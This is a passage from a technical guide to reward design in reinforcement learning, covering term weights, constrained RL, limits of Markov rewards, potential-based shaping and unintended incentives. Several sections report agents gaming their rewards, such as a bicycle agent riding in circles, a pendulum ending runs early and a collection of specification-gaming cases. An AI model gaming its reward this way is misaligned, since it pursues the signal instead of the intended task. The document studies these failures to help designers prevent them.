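A ratio of 20 here means that one hard brake counts as much as 20 minutes. If time is measured in seconds, the same preference needs a ratio of 1,200. Giving every term a weight of 1 is therefore not a neutral starting point. On a half-hour trip with three hard brakes, equal weights give a braking penalty of 3 and a time penalty of 1,800 if time is measured in seconds, or 0.5 if it is measured in hours.

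A term's influence depends on its weight, the size of the quantity and how often the agent collects it. The delivery robot, for instance, did better by hitting an obstacle when going round it took sixty extra units of energy. If the door is 40 metres away and the two routes take 300 and 240 units, the terms add up like this, ignoring discounting:

| Term | Weight | Going round | Hitting the obstacle | Difference |
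|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress | 1.0 | +40 | +40 | 0 |
| Energy | −0.1 | −30 | −24 | −6 |
| Collision | −5.0 | 0 | −5 | +5 |
| Arrival | 10.0 | +10 | +10 | 0 |
| Return | | 20 | 21 | −1 |

Energy has the smallest weight and decides the outcome. Progress makes the largest contribution and has no effect on the choice, because every run that reaches the door gains the same 40 metres. So the useful figure is how much a term's contribution changes from one trajectory to another, and a large average can be misleading. To measure it, the designer records each term separately and adds up its weighted, discounted values over a run:

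```python
def contributions(steps, weights, gamma):
    total = {name: 0.0 for name in weights}
    for t, terms in enumerate(steps):      # terms: one step's raw values
        for name, value in terms.items():
            total[name] += gamma**t * weights[name] * value
    return total
```

The runs should include good and bad behaviour, with some from a random agent, some from a half-trained one and a few failures steered by hand. If they all come from a well-trained robot that never hits anything, the collision term will seem to have no influence. The common trick of dividing each quantity by its typical size has the same problem, because the typical size depends on which agent produced the runs.

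### Weight sweeps with a simulated arm

Selder, Kristensson and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction*, tested how much the exact weights matter. They trained 517 policies to control a simulated human arm with 26 muscles. A typical run took 12 to 72 hours of computing. Each reward had up to three terms: a bonus for reaching a goal state, a penalty for the distance between fingertip and target, and a penalty for effort. They tried four formulas for effort: the first penalised large muscle commands, the second added a penalty for joint acceleration, the third added one for sudden changes in joint torque, and the fourth combined energy, jerk and work.

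Most of the policies were for three tasks. In choice reaction, the arm had four seconds to press whichever of four buttons matched a colour on a display. In pointing, it had to hold a fingertip inside a sphere for half a second. In tracking, it had to follow a moving sphere for ten seconds.

In choice reaction and pointing, policies trained without the bonus or without the distance term succeeded less than 25 per cent of the time. With the bonus alone, the arm could usually press only the green button. With the distance term alone, it moved to the correct button but touched it from the side without pressing it. Using both terms gave near-perfect success, except with some of the effort penalties. In tracking, the bonus alone was enough for accurate following. The arm collects that bonus at every moment it spends inside the sphere, so the bonus already guides its movement.

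Selder and colleagues then varied one weight at a time:

| Weight | Task | Values | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus | Choice reaction | 0 to 100 | 100% success from 0.5 upwards, except with the torque-change penalty; low success at 0 and 0.25 |
| Bonus | Tracking | 0 to 8 | Good from 0.125 to 1; less accurate at 8 |
| Distance | Choice reaction | 0.1 to 10 | Little effect above 1; lower weights failed with some effort penalties |
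| Effort | Choice reaction | 0.05 to 20 | Success tended to fall from about 2 upwards; above 10, three of the four formulas stopped the arm from completing the task |

In choice reaction, too large a bonus only slowed training, which took 12 million steps to settle with a weight of 8 and 24 million with a weight of 100. In tracking, a weight of 8 was harmful, probably because the bonus arrives more often. An episode of choice reaction has ten trials, so it can earn at most ten bonuses, worth 80 in total at that weight. If the tracking bonus arrives 20 times a second, the rate at which the researchers measured performance, ten seconds can earn 1,600.

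From these results Selder and colleagues drew up guidelines for designers to follow in order:

1. Include a term that guides the agent towards the target, such as distance.
2. Add a bonus for completing the task.
3. Adjust the bonus. If it ends the trial, raise it when the agent reaches the target but doesn't finish, and lower it when training takes too long. If the agent can collect it repeatedly, keep it small.
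4. Leave effort out at first, and add it only if the movement is unstable, for example if the arm trembles.
5. Balance effort against distance. If the agent doesn't approach the target, reduce effort or increase distance, and do the opposite if the movement is unsteady.

They checked the guidelines on two further tasks. In typing, a distance term and a bonus of 30 brought the character error rate to 10 per cent or less in two million training steps. Earlier work had needed five million steps and a two-stage training course to get below 10 per cent. With either term alone, the error rate was above 75 per cent. In the other task, the arm used a joystick to park a toy car. It succeeded in all ten test episodes when the reward combined a bonus of 1 with two distance terms, one from finger to joystick and one from car to parking space. It succeeded in 40 per cent of episodes with the distance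 terms alone and in none with the bonus alone.

That is decent evidence for the recipe, at least for tasks that amount to reaching something. It doesn't show that the guidelines help people, because the researchers who wrote them also applied them. It also doesn't show that the same weights would suit another learning algorithm, and rewards for Hungry-Thirsty transferred poorly between algorithms. Perhaps the most useful finding is that the weights on the bonus and the distance, which both encourage reaching the goal, could be wrong by a factor of ten or more without much harm. The weight on the effort penalty needed more care, since that term works against reaching the goal.

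### Limits in place of weights

In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021) showed how quickly good weights become harder to find as penalties are added. Working with the games company Ubisoft, they trained a game character to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90 per cent of the time, staying off lava 99 per cent of the time and keeping some energy in reserve 99 per cent of the time. They first used a weighted sum of the reward and penalties, and tried every combination of seven values for each penalty weight. With only the marker requirement, all seven weights produced a character that met it, and many also gave good navigation. When the lava requirement was added, 2 of 49 combinations produced a character that met both requirements and navigated well. With all three requirements, none of the 343 combinations did.

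A weight is also an odd way to write down "at most 1 per cent of the time in lava". The designer knows the limit and has to guess the price that will produce it. Constrained reinforcement learning takes the limit directly. The agent maximises its expected return from the main reward R, subject to J_k ≤ d_k for each requirement k, where J_k is how often the agent breaks the requirement and d_k is the most the designer will allow. During training the agent receives

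R − λ₁C₁ − λ₂C₂ − …

where C_k is 1 on a step that breaks requirement k and 0 otherwise. The λs, called Lagrange multipliers, do the work of penalty weights, but the algorithm adjusts them as training goes on:

λ_k ← max(0, λ_k + η(J_k − d_k))

Here η sets the size of the adjustment. If the limit is 1 per cent and the character spends 5 per cent of its steps in lava, the multiplier rises by 0.04η at each update until staying out of the lava gives a higher total reward. When the character spends less than 1 per cent of its steps there, the multiplier falls and the main reward counts for more again.

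This is still a weighted sum at any one moment, but sometimes no fixed weights will give the same result. Suppose an agent may spend at most 1 per cent of its steps in lava. A route through lava earns 10 and spends 3 per cent of its steps there, while a route of equal length around it earns 4 and spends none. The best policy within the limit takes the lava route one time in three, for an average of 6. With a fixed penalty below 2 per percentage point, the agent always takes the lava route, and above 2 it never does. At exactly 2 the routes are equally good, so the agent has no reason to prefer that mixture to any other.

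Constraints can also keep an agent from learning its task. When Roy and colleagues imposed five at once, the character learned to satisfy all of them but never to reach the goal. They solved this by adding another constraint, that it reach the goal in 99 per cent of episodes. If the agent can't meet a constraint, the multiplier on that constraint can keep growing until learning collapses. This happened in a test where the character was never supposed to touch the ground. Rescaling the multipliers so that they and the main reward's weight always added up to 1 prevented it.

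Legged robots have become the main practical test of constraints. Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023) write in *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints* that engineers commonly give these robots ten or more reward terms and may spend months on the weights. They trained seven robots, six with four legs and one with two, using three reward terms and tuning a single coefficient. They turned the rest into constraints, with limits in physical units that engineers can often copy from the robot's specifications. To enforce the limits, they added a penalty that climbs steeply as a quantity approaches its limit, instead of using multipliers, which they considered prone to unstable training.

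Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the clearest comparison with weights in *ECO*, where they taught a 70-centimetre humanoid robot to walk. They first tried nine weights for an energy penalty, from 0.001 to 0.1. The low ones failed to save energy and the high ones made the robot fall. With an energy limit and an automatic multiplier instead, the robot walked steadily, whereas the weighted reward needed about 2.3 times as much energy. But they still had to search for the limit, which took around four hours each time, and the result differed between speeds. They also kept to two constraints, because it was harder to get training to converge with more.

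*Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion* (Panchal, Kleyko and colleagues, September 2026) describes a way to keep a humanoid robot's arms steady while its legs react to rough ground, without using multipliers. The method limits joint acceleration to 20 radians per second squared in the upper body and 600 in the lower. As a joint approaches its limit, the training episode becomes more likely to end, and the robot loses the rewards it would have earned afterwards. On the real robot, the upper body's commands changed 2.50 times less from step to step than with smoothness rewards, and its acceleration was 2.18 times lower. The same limits worked on several kinds of terrain. The main reward still had at least eight hand-weighted terms, so the method removed only part of the tuning.

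A designer can go further and drop the reward altogether. In *Constraints as Rewards*, Ishihara, Takasugi and colleagues (2025) used only constraints to define the task of standing up for a six-legged Sony robot with wheels. The robot had to end in the right pose with its body level, and it could not fall, touch the floor with its body or swing its legs too fast. It learned to stand this way, whereas five handwritten rewards all failed to bring it to the target pose. Those rewards were simple, with one term for pose and a penalty for falling, and Ishihara and colleagues don't claim that no reward could work.

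Constraints of this kind usually limit an average, so a robot can meet them and still occasionally do something disastrous. It may also break the limit freely during training. *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (2025) addresses the training problem by shifting the balance from reward to penalty as the robot nears a limit, and reports that a physical four-legged robot learned to walk within an hour without falling. An agent also gains nothing by staying well inside a limit. If the designer allows 1 per cent of steps in lava and lava is a useful shortcut, the agent will use the whole allowance. Where less is always better, as with the taxi's hard braking, a weight expresses the preference more accurately.

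### A task that no reward on single steps can express

A designer who uses weights or multipliers assumes that the task can be scored one step at a time. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, proved that some tasks can't be. They let the designer name a set of acceptable policies, and asked whether a reward that ignores everything before the current step could make all of those policies optimal and every other policy worse. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward (Extended Abstract)* gives a simple example of a task with no such reward, in which an agent on a grid may move in any direction as long as it always moves in the same one.

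A miniature version shows the problem. Suppose there are two cells, A and B, the agent alternates between them whatever it does, and in each cell it chooses left or right. Write A_left for the total reward that a policy collects by choosing left whenever it is in A, and so on. The four policies then have these returns:

| Policy | Acceptable? | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Left in both cells | Yes | A_left + B_left |
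| Right in both cells | Yes | A_right + B_right |
| Left in A, right in B | No | A_left + B_right |
| Right in A, left in B | No | A_right + B_left |

The two acceptable returns have the same sum as the two unacceptable ones, so the acceptable returns can't both be higher than both unacceptable ones, whatever numbers the designer picks. The reward for going left in B would have to depend on what the agent does in A, which isn't possible when rewards are defined on single steps.

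Abel and colleagues found that such cases need not be contrived. They drew random sets of acceptable policies in small random worlds, and in nearly all the conditions they tried, some of the sets were impossible to express as a reward. But some impossible cases matter less than they seem to. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) describes one in which the two policies differ only in a state that neither ever reaches, so nobody watching could tell them apart. For a small world with known rules, Abel and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists.

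The usual remedy is to record the relevant history so that the reward can depend on it. If the state includes the direction of the agent's first move, the designer can penalise every move that doesn't match it. *LTL and Beyond*, by Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues, represents this history with reward machines, which are diagrams of a task's stages with a separate reward function for each stage. One example in the paper is opening a freezer, taking something out and closing it again. The closed door looks the same before and after, but the machine moves to a later stage once the food is out, so the designer can reward closing the door only in that stage.

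Another option is to keep several rewards separate instead of adding them up. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that for any set of deterministic policies (ones that always choose the same action in the same state), some collection of separate rewards picks out that set, but it gives no algorithm for finding the collection. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways of specifying an objective and finds none that is both the most expressive and straightforward to optimise with current methods. Reward machines and temporal logic formulas can each express objectives that the other can't.

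## When can hints be added to a reward without changing the goal?

When a task gives an agent too little reward to learn from, designers add hints in the form of a shaping reward, F. The agent then trains on R + F, where R is the reward for the task itself. A hint is safe if the best policies for R + F are also the best policies for R. Many sensible-sounding hints fail this condition, but *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) gives a form of F that meets it in every task.

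### The bicycle that rode in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, according to their account, which Klassen (2016) quotes in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*.

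Suppose the goal is 1,000 metres away and the agent earns one point for each metre of progress. If it rides in a circle with a radius of 30 metres, each lap takes it 60 metres closer to the goal and then 60 metres further away, so it earns 60 points per lap. Riding straight to the goal earns 1,000 points and ends the run, but 17 laps earn 1,020 and the agent can keep going. If the agent also loses one point for each metre of retreat, a lap earns 60 − 60 = 0 points, and circling is no longer worthwhile.

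### Rewards based on a potential

Ng and colleagues turned this repair into a general rule. The designer chooses a function Φ (phi), called the potential, which gives each state a number for how promising it is. For the bicycle, Φ could be minus the distance to the goal. The shaping reward for moving from state s to state s′ is

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor used in training. To see why this is safe, add up the discounted shaping rewards along a trajectory s₀, s₁, …, s_N:

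[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket adds γΦ(s₁) and the second subtracts it again. The same happens with every state in between, so the sum collapses like a telescope to

γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

If the potential of the final state is zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains. This term depends only on the starting state, so the agent's actions can't affect it. Shaping therefore changes the expected return of every policy by the same amount, and their ranking stays the same. The same is true of a run that never ends if γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded, because γᴺ shrinks to zero.

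With discounting, a single lap no longer cancels exactly, but circling still gains nothing over riding to the goal. Suppose the goal is 10 metres away, the agent moves one metre per step, and γ is 0.99. The agent can go straight to the goal, or take two steps towards it and two steps back for ever. These are its discounted totals from shaping:

| Behaviour | One point per metre of progress, no charge for retreat | Potential-based, Φ = −distance |
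|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 9.6 | 10 |
| Back and forth for ever | 50.5 | 10 |

With the potential-based hint, the two behaviours tie, and the reward for the task decides between them.

The delivery robot's progress term, the distance before a step minus the distance after it, has this form when γ is 1. If training uses a γ of 0.99, the designer should multiply the distance after the step by 0.99. Otherwise, the term equals a potential-based hint plus a penalty at each step equal to 1 per cent of the remaining distance. That penalty may be harmless, but it can change which of two routes the robot chooses.

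Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other kind of added reward can make the wrong policy optimal unless the designer knows more about the task. One-off bonuses for milestones are an example. An agent can't collect them repeatedly, but *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that they can still change which trajectories earn the most reward.

A designer can often easily turn an unsafe hint into a safe one. If a robot gets a point for every step it holds a cup, it may never put the cup down. If the designer instead sets Φ to 5 while the robot holds the cup and 0 otherwise, the robot gains about 5 for picking it up and loses 5 for putting it down.

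The ideal potential is the value of each state under the best policy, meaning the return the agent can expect from there. With this potential, the task reward and the hint add up to zero on average for the best action and to less than zero for any worse one, so the agent only has to look one step ahead. A designer who knew these values wouldn't need to train an agent, but a rough estimate can still help. Klassen describes a test by Ng and colleagues on a grid where each move earns a reward of −1 and succeeds 80 per cent of the time. They estimated a state's value as minus the number of cells to the goal, divided by 0.8.

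Potential-based shaping is also a way to follow Sutton and Barto's advice to put knowledge into the agent's initial value function. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that adding Φ to the agent's initial value estimates produces the same updates throughout learning as adding the shaping rewards.

### Where a run ends

The proof holds only if the final potential is zero, a condition that is easy to overlook. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two final states, one with a reward of 0 and the other with a reward of 100. Suppose the designer gives the first a potential of 1,000 and the second a potential of 10. From a neighbouring state with a potential of 0, and with γ at 0.9, the agent gets 900 for entering the first state and 109 for entering the second. Setting both final potentials to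 zero makes the second state the better choice again.

This applies to failures as well as successes. Minus the distance to the door is already zero at the door, but it isn't zero where the delivery robot crashes. If a crash ends the run, the code has to set the potential to zero there:

```python
def shaping(phi_before, phi_after, gamma, task_over):
    next_phi = 0.0 if task_over else phi_after
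    return gamma * next_phi - phi_before
```

A robot that crashes 15 metres from the door now gets +15 on that step. Over the whole run, the hint adds the same amount whether the robot crashes or arrives, so it gives no reason to prefer crashing. But an untrained agent hasn't learned what it loses by ending the run early. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, measured the effect on a small grid with a strip of lava. Their potential was based on the straight-line distance to the goal and scaled to start at −1. Halfway to the goal, a step into lava earned a shaping reward of about 0.5, while the best step towards the goal earned about 0.12. This potential more than doubled deaths early in training.

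Time limits are less clear-cut. Grześ argues that the potential must be zero wherever a run stops, including at a step limit. Müller and Kudenko (2025) followed this rule in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. When the potentials were large and negative, the jump to zero at the limit gave the agent a large reward, and some agents kept returning to the cell where an earlier run had stopped. Khabibullaev and Dandekar instead kept the ordinary potential at their limit of 324 steps, where discounting had reduced the leftover term to about 4 per cent of the potential.

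The right final potential depends on whether the time limit is part of the task. If the task lasts 200 steps, as in Hungry-Thirsty, the final potential should be zero. If the limit only keeps training runs short, and the algorithm estimates what the agent would have earned by continuing, the final state should keep its ordinary potential, because that estimate includes the rest of the shaping rewards.

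### Scale and offset

Adding a constant to the potential of every non-final state leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, but it can determine whether an agent learns quickly or not at all. Müller and Kudenko explain why using Q-learning that starts with the same estimate Q₀ for every action. The first time the agent tries an action, the estimate for that action rises if the reward is above (1 − γ)Q₀ and falls if it is below. A useful hint therefore makes the reward higher than this threshold for steps towards the goal and lower for all other steps.

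Suppose Q₀ is 0, γ is 0.99 and the agent is 50 metres from the goal. These are the shaping rewards for its first move under two potentials that differ only by a constant:

| Move | Φ = −distance | Φ = 100 − distance |
|---|---|---|
| One metre forward | +1.49 | +0.49 |
| Standing still | +0.50 | −0.50 |
| One metre back | −0.49 | −1.49 |

The first potential encourages a new agent to stand still. The second corrects this but creates a problem at the end of the run. One metre from the goal the potential is 99, and it must drop to zero at the goal, so the last step earns −99. Unless reaching the goal is worth more than 99, the agent's first visit will make reaching it look like a mistake. Müller and Kudenko show more generally that if Q₀ is 0 and the task gives no reward until the goal, the potentials should lie between 0 and the reward for reaching the goal.

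They tested the effect on a 25-by-25 grid, using the ideal potential. Agents with starting estimates of 0 learned quickly, but those starting at −1 or 1 did not settle on a good policy within 100,000 steps. The offset also mattered for agents with neural networks. In Mountain Car, where a car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley and loses 1 point per step, agents solved the task reliably with only two of the offsets tried. The better one raised every non-final reward by 1, which cancelled the penalty per step. In Cart Pole, a balancing task, shaping helped agents learn faster when the offset did not raise the rewards, but they failed when it did.

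### How well potential-based shaping works

The guarantee is that the best policy stays the same, but the agent may still fail to find it. Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested this in 160 training runs with PPO. Their agents saw only a small area around themselves and had to cross a nine-by-nine grid through the single gap in a line of lava or wall.

In the lava task, a potential based on the shortest walkable path clearly sped up learning. The straight-line potential made no detectable difference compared with no hint, probably because it often directed the agent toward the lava instead of the gap. A bonus for progress with no penalty for retreat failed in all 20 runs. The shortest-path potential also sometimes failed in the wall task, where some agents with the smallest field of view got stuck in loops and never learned. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspected that the small reward for standing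 still caused the loops, but changing the offset did not stop them.

Results elsewhere are mixed too. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found that potential-based terms barely sped up learning for a humanoid robot, but were much less sensitive to their scale than ordinary shaping terms, which could save a designer a lot of tuning. In *RECREG* (2026), which trains agents under safety rules, an automatically generated potential made learning less stable and led to a suboptimal policy. With a different learning algorithm, the agent learned a policy that was safe but earned no reward. Another potential-based scheme in the same paper improved both safety and task performance.

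Several projects try to save designers from having to invent a potential. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) uses the agent's own value estimates as the potential. Khabibullaev and Dandekar say this helps in some environments and hurts in others. *Rewarding DINO* (2026) trains a model to score camera images of a robot arm at work and uses the score as a potential on top of a plain reward for success. Most of the eight tasks could be solved only with this hint or a dense reward, and one could not be solved with either.

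*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) keeps improving its potential while the agent trains. This is safe in principle, because the telescoping sum only requires that the number subtracted when the agent leaves a state matches the number added when it arrived. This match is harder to ensure in modern software, which often stores old steps and learns from them again after the potential has changed. In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) treats how fast hints can change without making learning unstable as an open question.

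### What makes a correct reward quick to learn from

In *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (2022), Sowerby, Zhou and Littman generated about ten million random reward functions for a small grid with a goal and a lava cell. Only 5,000 of them made the intended policy best, and Q-learning agents learned that policy at very different speeds depending on which of these rewards they were given.

Sowerby and colleagues relate learning speed to two properties of the reward. One is the action gap, the difference in expected return between the best action and the second best. If the gap is tiny, small errors in the agent's estimates can hide it. The other is how far ahead the agent has to look. They measure this by finding the lowest discount factor at which the reward still produces the intended policy. The lower that discount factor is, the less the agent depends on distant rewards.

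They then calculated rewards with a large gap and a short look-ahead, and compared them on a chain of 60 states with the goal at the far end. Their results support three pieces of advice:

- **Penalise steps.** A reward of −1 per step gave an action gap of 0.0485, against 0.0024 for a reward of 1 at the goal and nothing before it. It also led to faster learning. If all estimates start at zero, each action the agent tries soon looks worse than the ones it hasn't tried, so it explores systematically.
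- **Make rewards for subgoals rise towards the goal.** Sowerby and colleagues placed a subgoal at every third state. When all the subgoals had the same reward of −0.7, against −1 for ordinary states, agents learned more slowly than with no subgoals at all. Rewards that rose along the chain sped up learning.
- **Use dense rewards only if they are carefully designed.** A calculated reward for every state worked well, but another dense reward with an action gap near zero did much worse, although both made the same policy best.

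The gains can be modest. On the small grid, the calculated reward raised the number of correct actions in 100,000 steps from 83,666 to 88,364. The designer must already know the intended policy to do the calculation, so it is better for finding general principles than for designing a reward for an unsolved task. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* has the same limitation where it relies on an expert who already has the best policy, although it can also adapt the reward to the learner's current behavior.

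### When hints save training

Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022), in *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, studied how much training a hint can save. In their method, the hint is a rough estimate of each state's value, and the designer assumes that the true value is at most β times the estimate. The agent gets a temporary bonus for trying unfamiliar actions, which is larger where the hint gives a higher value and fades as the agent gains experience. The agent also caps its optimistic estimate of each action's value at the highest value the hint allows. If that cap is below what the agent could get elsewhere, the agent soon stops trying the action and never has to explore the states that lie beyond it.

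How much a hint helps therefore depends on how much of the environment it rules out. In one simulated maze, the agent started in the middle of a double corridor with the goal on the left. The hint let it ignore the right-hand half, and it learned much faster than an agent without the hint. In a single corridor, where every agent had to go the same way, the hint helped much less. Moderately inaccurate hints, with β at 1.2 or 1.5, worked about equally well, but very inaccurate ones slowed learning, especially in mazes with only a few routes to the goal.

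### Working without a guarantee

Gupta and colleagues concede that practitioners rarely use potential-based shaping. Most rely on carefully tuned hints with no guarantee that the goal stays the same, even in some of the largest applications, such as an agent that plays the video game Dota 2. Most of the driving papers that Knox and colleagues reviewed also used such hints. These systems show that such hints can work after enough tuning, as the thirst penalty did in Hungry-Thirsty.

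Still, the designer of such a system can't tell from the training reward whether the hints have displaced the goal. Like Booth and colleagues, Knox and colleagues recommend keeping the task reward separate from the hints, and they add that designers should report both the shaped return and the task return. If the shaped return rises while the task return falls, the agent is pursuing the hints at the expense of the task.

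Designers can also fade the hints out by multiplying F by a weight that falls from 1 to 0 during training, so that by the end the agent is learning from the task reward alone. This works best if the agent regularly reaches the goal by the time the hints disappear. An agent that has only learned to ride a bicycle in circles will get no reward once the hints are gone, and so no indication of what to do instead.

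Another option is to keep the reward unchanged and give the agent a better starting policy, for example by training it to imitate a person or a simple control program. If the imitation sometimes succeeds at the task, even a sparse reward gives the algorithm a signal to learn from. However, the designer needs good examples, and an agent that explores too little may never improve on them.

A curriculum keeps the reward unchanged and makes the task easier at first. Randløv (2000), in *Shaping in Reinforcement Learning by Changing the Physics of the Problem*, proposed changing the task's physics; a designer might begin with a bicycle that is hard to tip over. The designer can also start the agent close to the goal. An agent choosing at random among four actions will almost never find a particular sequence of twenty moves, but it will find the last five about once in a thousand attempts. Once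 the agent has learned those, the designer can move the start five moves further back, and the agent again has only five new moves to find.

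## Which reward designs create unintended incentives?

Step penalties, survival bonuses, discounting and time limits can reward the wrong behaviour, just as unsafe hints can. A designer can often find the fault on paper by adding up the return for the intended behaviour and comparing it with the return for a lazy or reckless alternative.

In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) describe a collection of about 60 cases of reward hacking, which they call specification gaming. The collection, *Specification Gaming Examples*, draws on papers, videos, bug reports and a tweet. It is evidence that reward hacking happens, but it doesn't measure how often.

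### Runs that end too early or too late

Suppose a walking robot starts 20 steps from its goal, and a run ends when the robot falls, reaches the goal or has used up 200 steps. Without discounting, these are the returns for three behaviours, with the best in bold:

| Reward function | Fall on the first step | Stand still | Walk to the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 per step, −10 for a fall | **−11** | −200 | −20 |
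| −1 per step, −50 for a fall | −51 | −200 | **−20** |
| −1 per step, −1,000 for a fall | −1,001 | −200 | **−20** |
| +1 per step, −10 for a fall, +50 at the goal | −9 | **200** | 70 |
| +1 per step, −10 for a fall, +200 at the goal | −9 | 200 | **220** |

If a robot is penalized at every step and only mildly for falling, it gets the most reward by falling at once. *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) documents this problem with a simulated pendulum that had to stay upright. The pendulum was penalized at every step, and the run ended if it tipped too far. This created a false optimum in which the policy drove the pendulum past the limit to avoid further penalties.

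Raising the penalty for a fall to 50 fixes the example, but a very large penalty can make standing still better than trying to walk. Suppose a half-trained robot falls in one attempt out of five, on average halfway to the goal. With a penalty of 1,000, trying to walk has an expected return of −218, compared with −200 for standing still. Another fix is to turn each cost into a reward between 0 and 1, so that staying up longer never lowers the return. *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* recommends this as a default, but reports that it slowed optimisation.

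Rewarding every step can also discourage a robot from finishing its task. In the table, a survival bonus of 1 per step gives the robot 200 for standing still, while walking to the goal for a bonus of 50 gives it only 70 in total. Raising the goal bonus to 200 makes walking better, but only if the robot walks reliably. If it falls halfway in one attempt out of ten, walking earns 198 on average, which is less than the 200 for standing still.

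A bonus for staying upright can reward a robot for standing still. In OpenAI Gym, a standard set of test environments, the Humanoid robot earned 5 points for every step it stayed up, or 5,000 over a full run of 1,000 steps. *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* (2018) reports that survival bonuses in Gym led to policies that kept simulated robots standing still for the whole run, and *Multitask Neuroevolution for Reinforcement Learning with Long and Short Episodes* (2022) reports the same for Humanoid. Both projects subtracted the bonus during training.

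Removing the survival bonus does not suit every learner. Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020), in *Learning to Locomote*, used a different algorithm to train a two-legged walker with survival bonuses of 0, 1 and 5, and tested every policy without the bonus. With no bonus, the walker fell forward and rarely discovered a gait. With a bonus of 5, it balanced and never took a step. The bonus of 1 did much better than either, so here the designer had to tune the bonus.

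*Deep Dive into Model-free Reinforcement Learning for Biological and Robotic Systems* (2024) warns about agents that deliberately fail early or linger just outside the region where a run would end. It suggests that when an agent succeeds, the algorithm should add its estimate of what the agent would have earned by continuing, so that finishing doesn't forfeit the remaining bonuses. Knox instead advises giving final states a value of zero in all but very unusual circumstances. Knox's rule is easier to check by hand, because an agent never acts from a final state and so gathers no experience that would correct the estimate.

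Sometimes the learning code creates the unintended incentive. *DERAIL* (2020) includes a test with three states, in which the agent can either move back and forth until time runs out or end the run early. The agent should keep moving in the version where every reward is +1, and end the run early in the version where every reward is −1. An algorithm with a built-in bias towards ending runs will do very well in the −1 version but fail the +1 version.

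### Distant rewards that shrink to nothing

With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 100 that arrives fifty steps from now is worth 100 × 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5. An agent choosing between that reward and 1 point now will take the 1 point. At 0.99, the later reward is worth about 60, so the agent waits for it. The preference switches at a discount factor of about 0.91.

Knox suggests converting the discount factor into time. A self-driving car often makes ten decisions per second. This is how long it takes a reward to shrink to a tenth of its value:

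| Discount factor | Time until a reward counts for 10% |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.2 seconds |
| 0.99 | 23 seconds |
| 0.999 | 230 seconds |

Even with a discount factor of 0.99, at ten steps per second, a penalty of 100 for a crash one minute away counts for about 0.24 now. A designer who chose 0.99 because it looked close to 1 might not expect that.

Discounting also shrinks distant penalties, which gives an agent an incentive to put them off. In *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End*, Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2022) trained a four-legged robot to reach a target within six seconds. The robot received the main reward only for its position during the last second, and was penalized for effort along the way. It learned to wait until the last moment and then run to the target.

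Suppose a run lasts 300 steps and the robot needs 50 of them to walk to its goal. Each walking step carries a penalty of 1, waiting carries none, and the reward at the end is the same whenever the robot walks. With a discount factor of 0.99, the total penalty is 39.5 if the robot walks straight away and 3.2 if it waits 250 steps first. The robot uses just as much energy if it waits, but discounting reduces the penalty for using that energy later.

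Rudin and colleagues added a penalty for moving at less than 0.1 metres per second while more than half a metre from the target. In the example, a waiting penalty above about 0.4 per step would be enough. But the designer must then choose another weight and two thresholds, and a robot could still creep along just above the minimum speed before rushing. Removing the discount would fix the cause, and Knox recommends defining any task that has an end without one. However, the learning algorithm may still need a discount to train stably. Rudin and colleagues say this is true of PPO, the algorithm they used.

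### Clocks the agent cannot see

*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) uses a tiny problem to show what a hidden time limit does. An agent starts in state A, where it can wait for 0 points or jump to state B for 1 point. In B it loses 1 point on every remaining step. In a ten-step run, jumping on the last step earns 1 point, while jumping on the first earns 1 − 9 = −8.

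An agent that can see the clock learns to wait and then jump. To an agent without a clock, A looks the same on every step. If that agent always makes the same choice at A, it can only jump at once or never, and it learns never to jump.

As with the final potential in shaping, the right fix depends on whether the time limit is part of the task. If it is, the designer should include the remaining time in what the agent observes. Pardo and colleagues did this with PPO on 19 simulated control tasks, and it generally made training better and more stable. However, the agent may then behave recklessly near the end. Their one-legged Hopper robot, rewarded for travelling forward, learned to throw itself forward just before time ran out.

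That is sensible if the run really ends there, but a robot that has to keep going would fall over. If the limit exists only to keep training runs short, the algorithm should instead add its estimate of the future return when time runs out. With this change, a Hopper trained on runs of only 200 steps learned to keep hopping for at least a million steps, about two hours. This requires a reasonable estimate, because errors in it affect the training signal.

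### Thresholds and events that pay again

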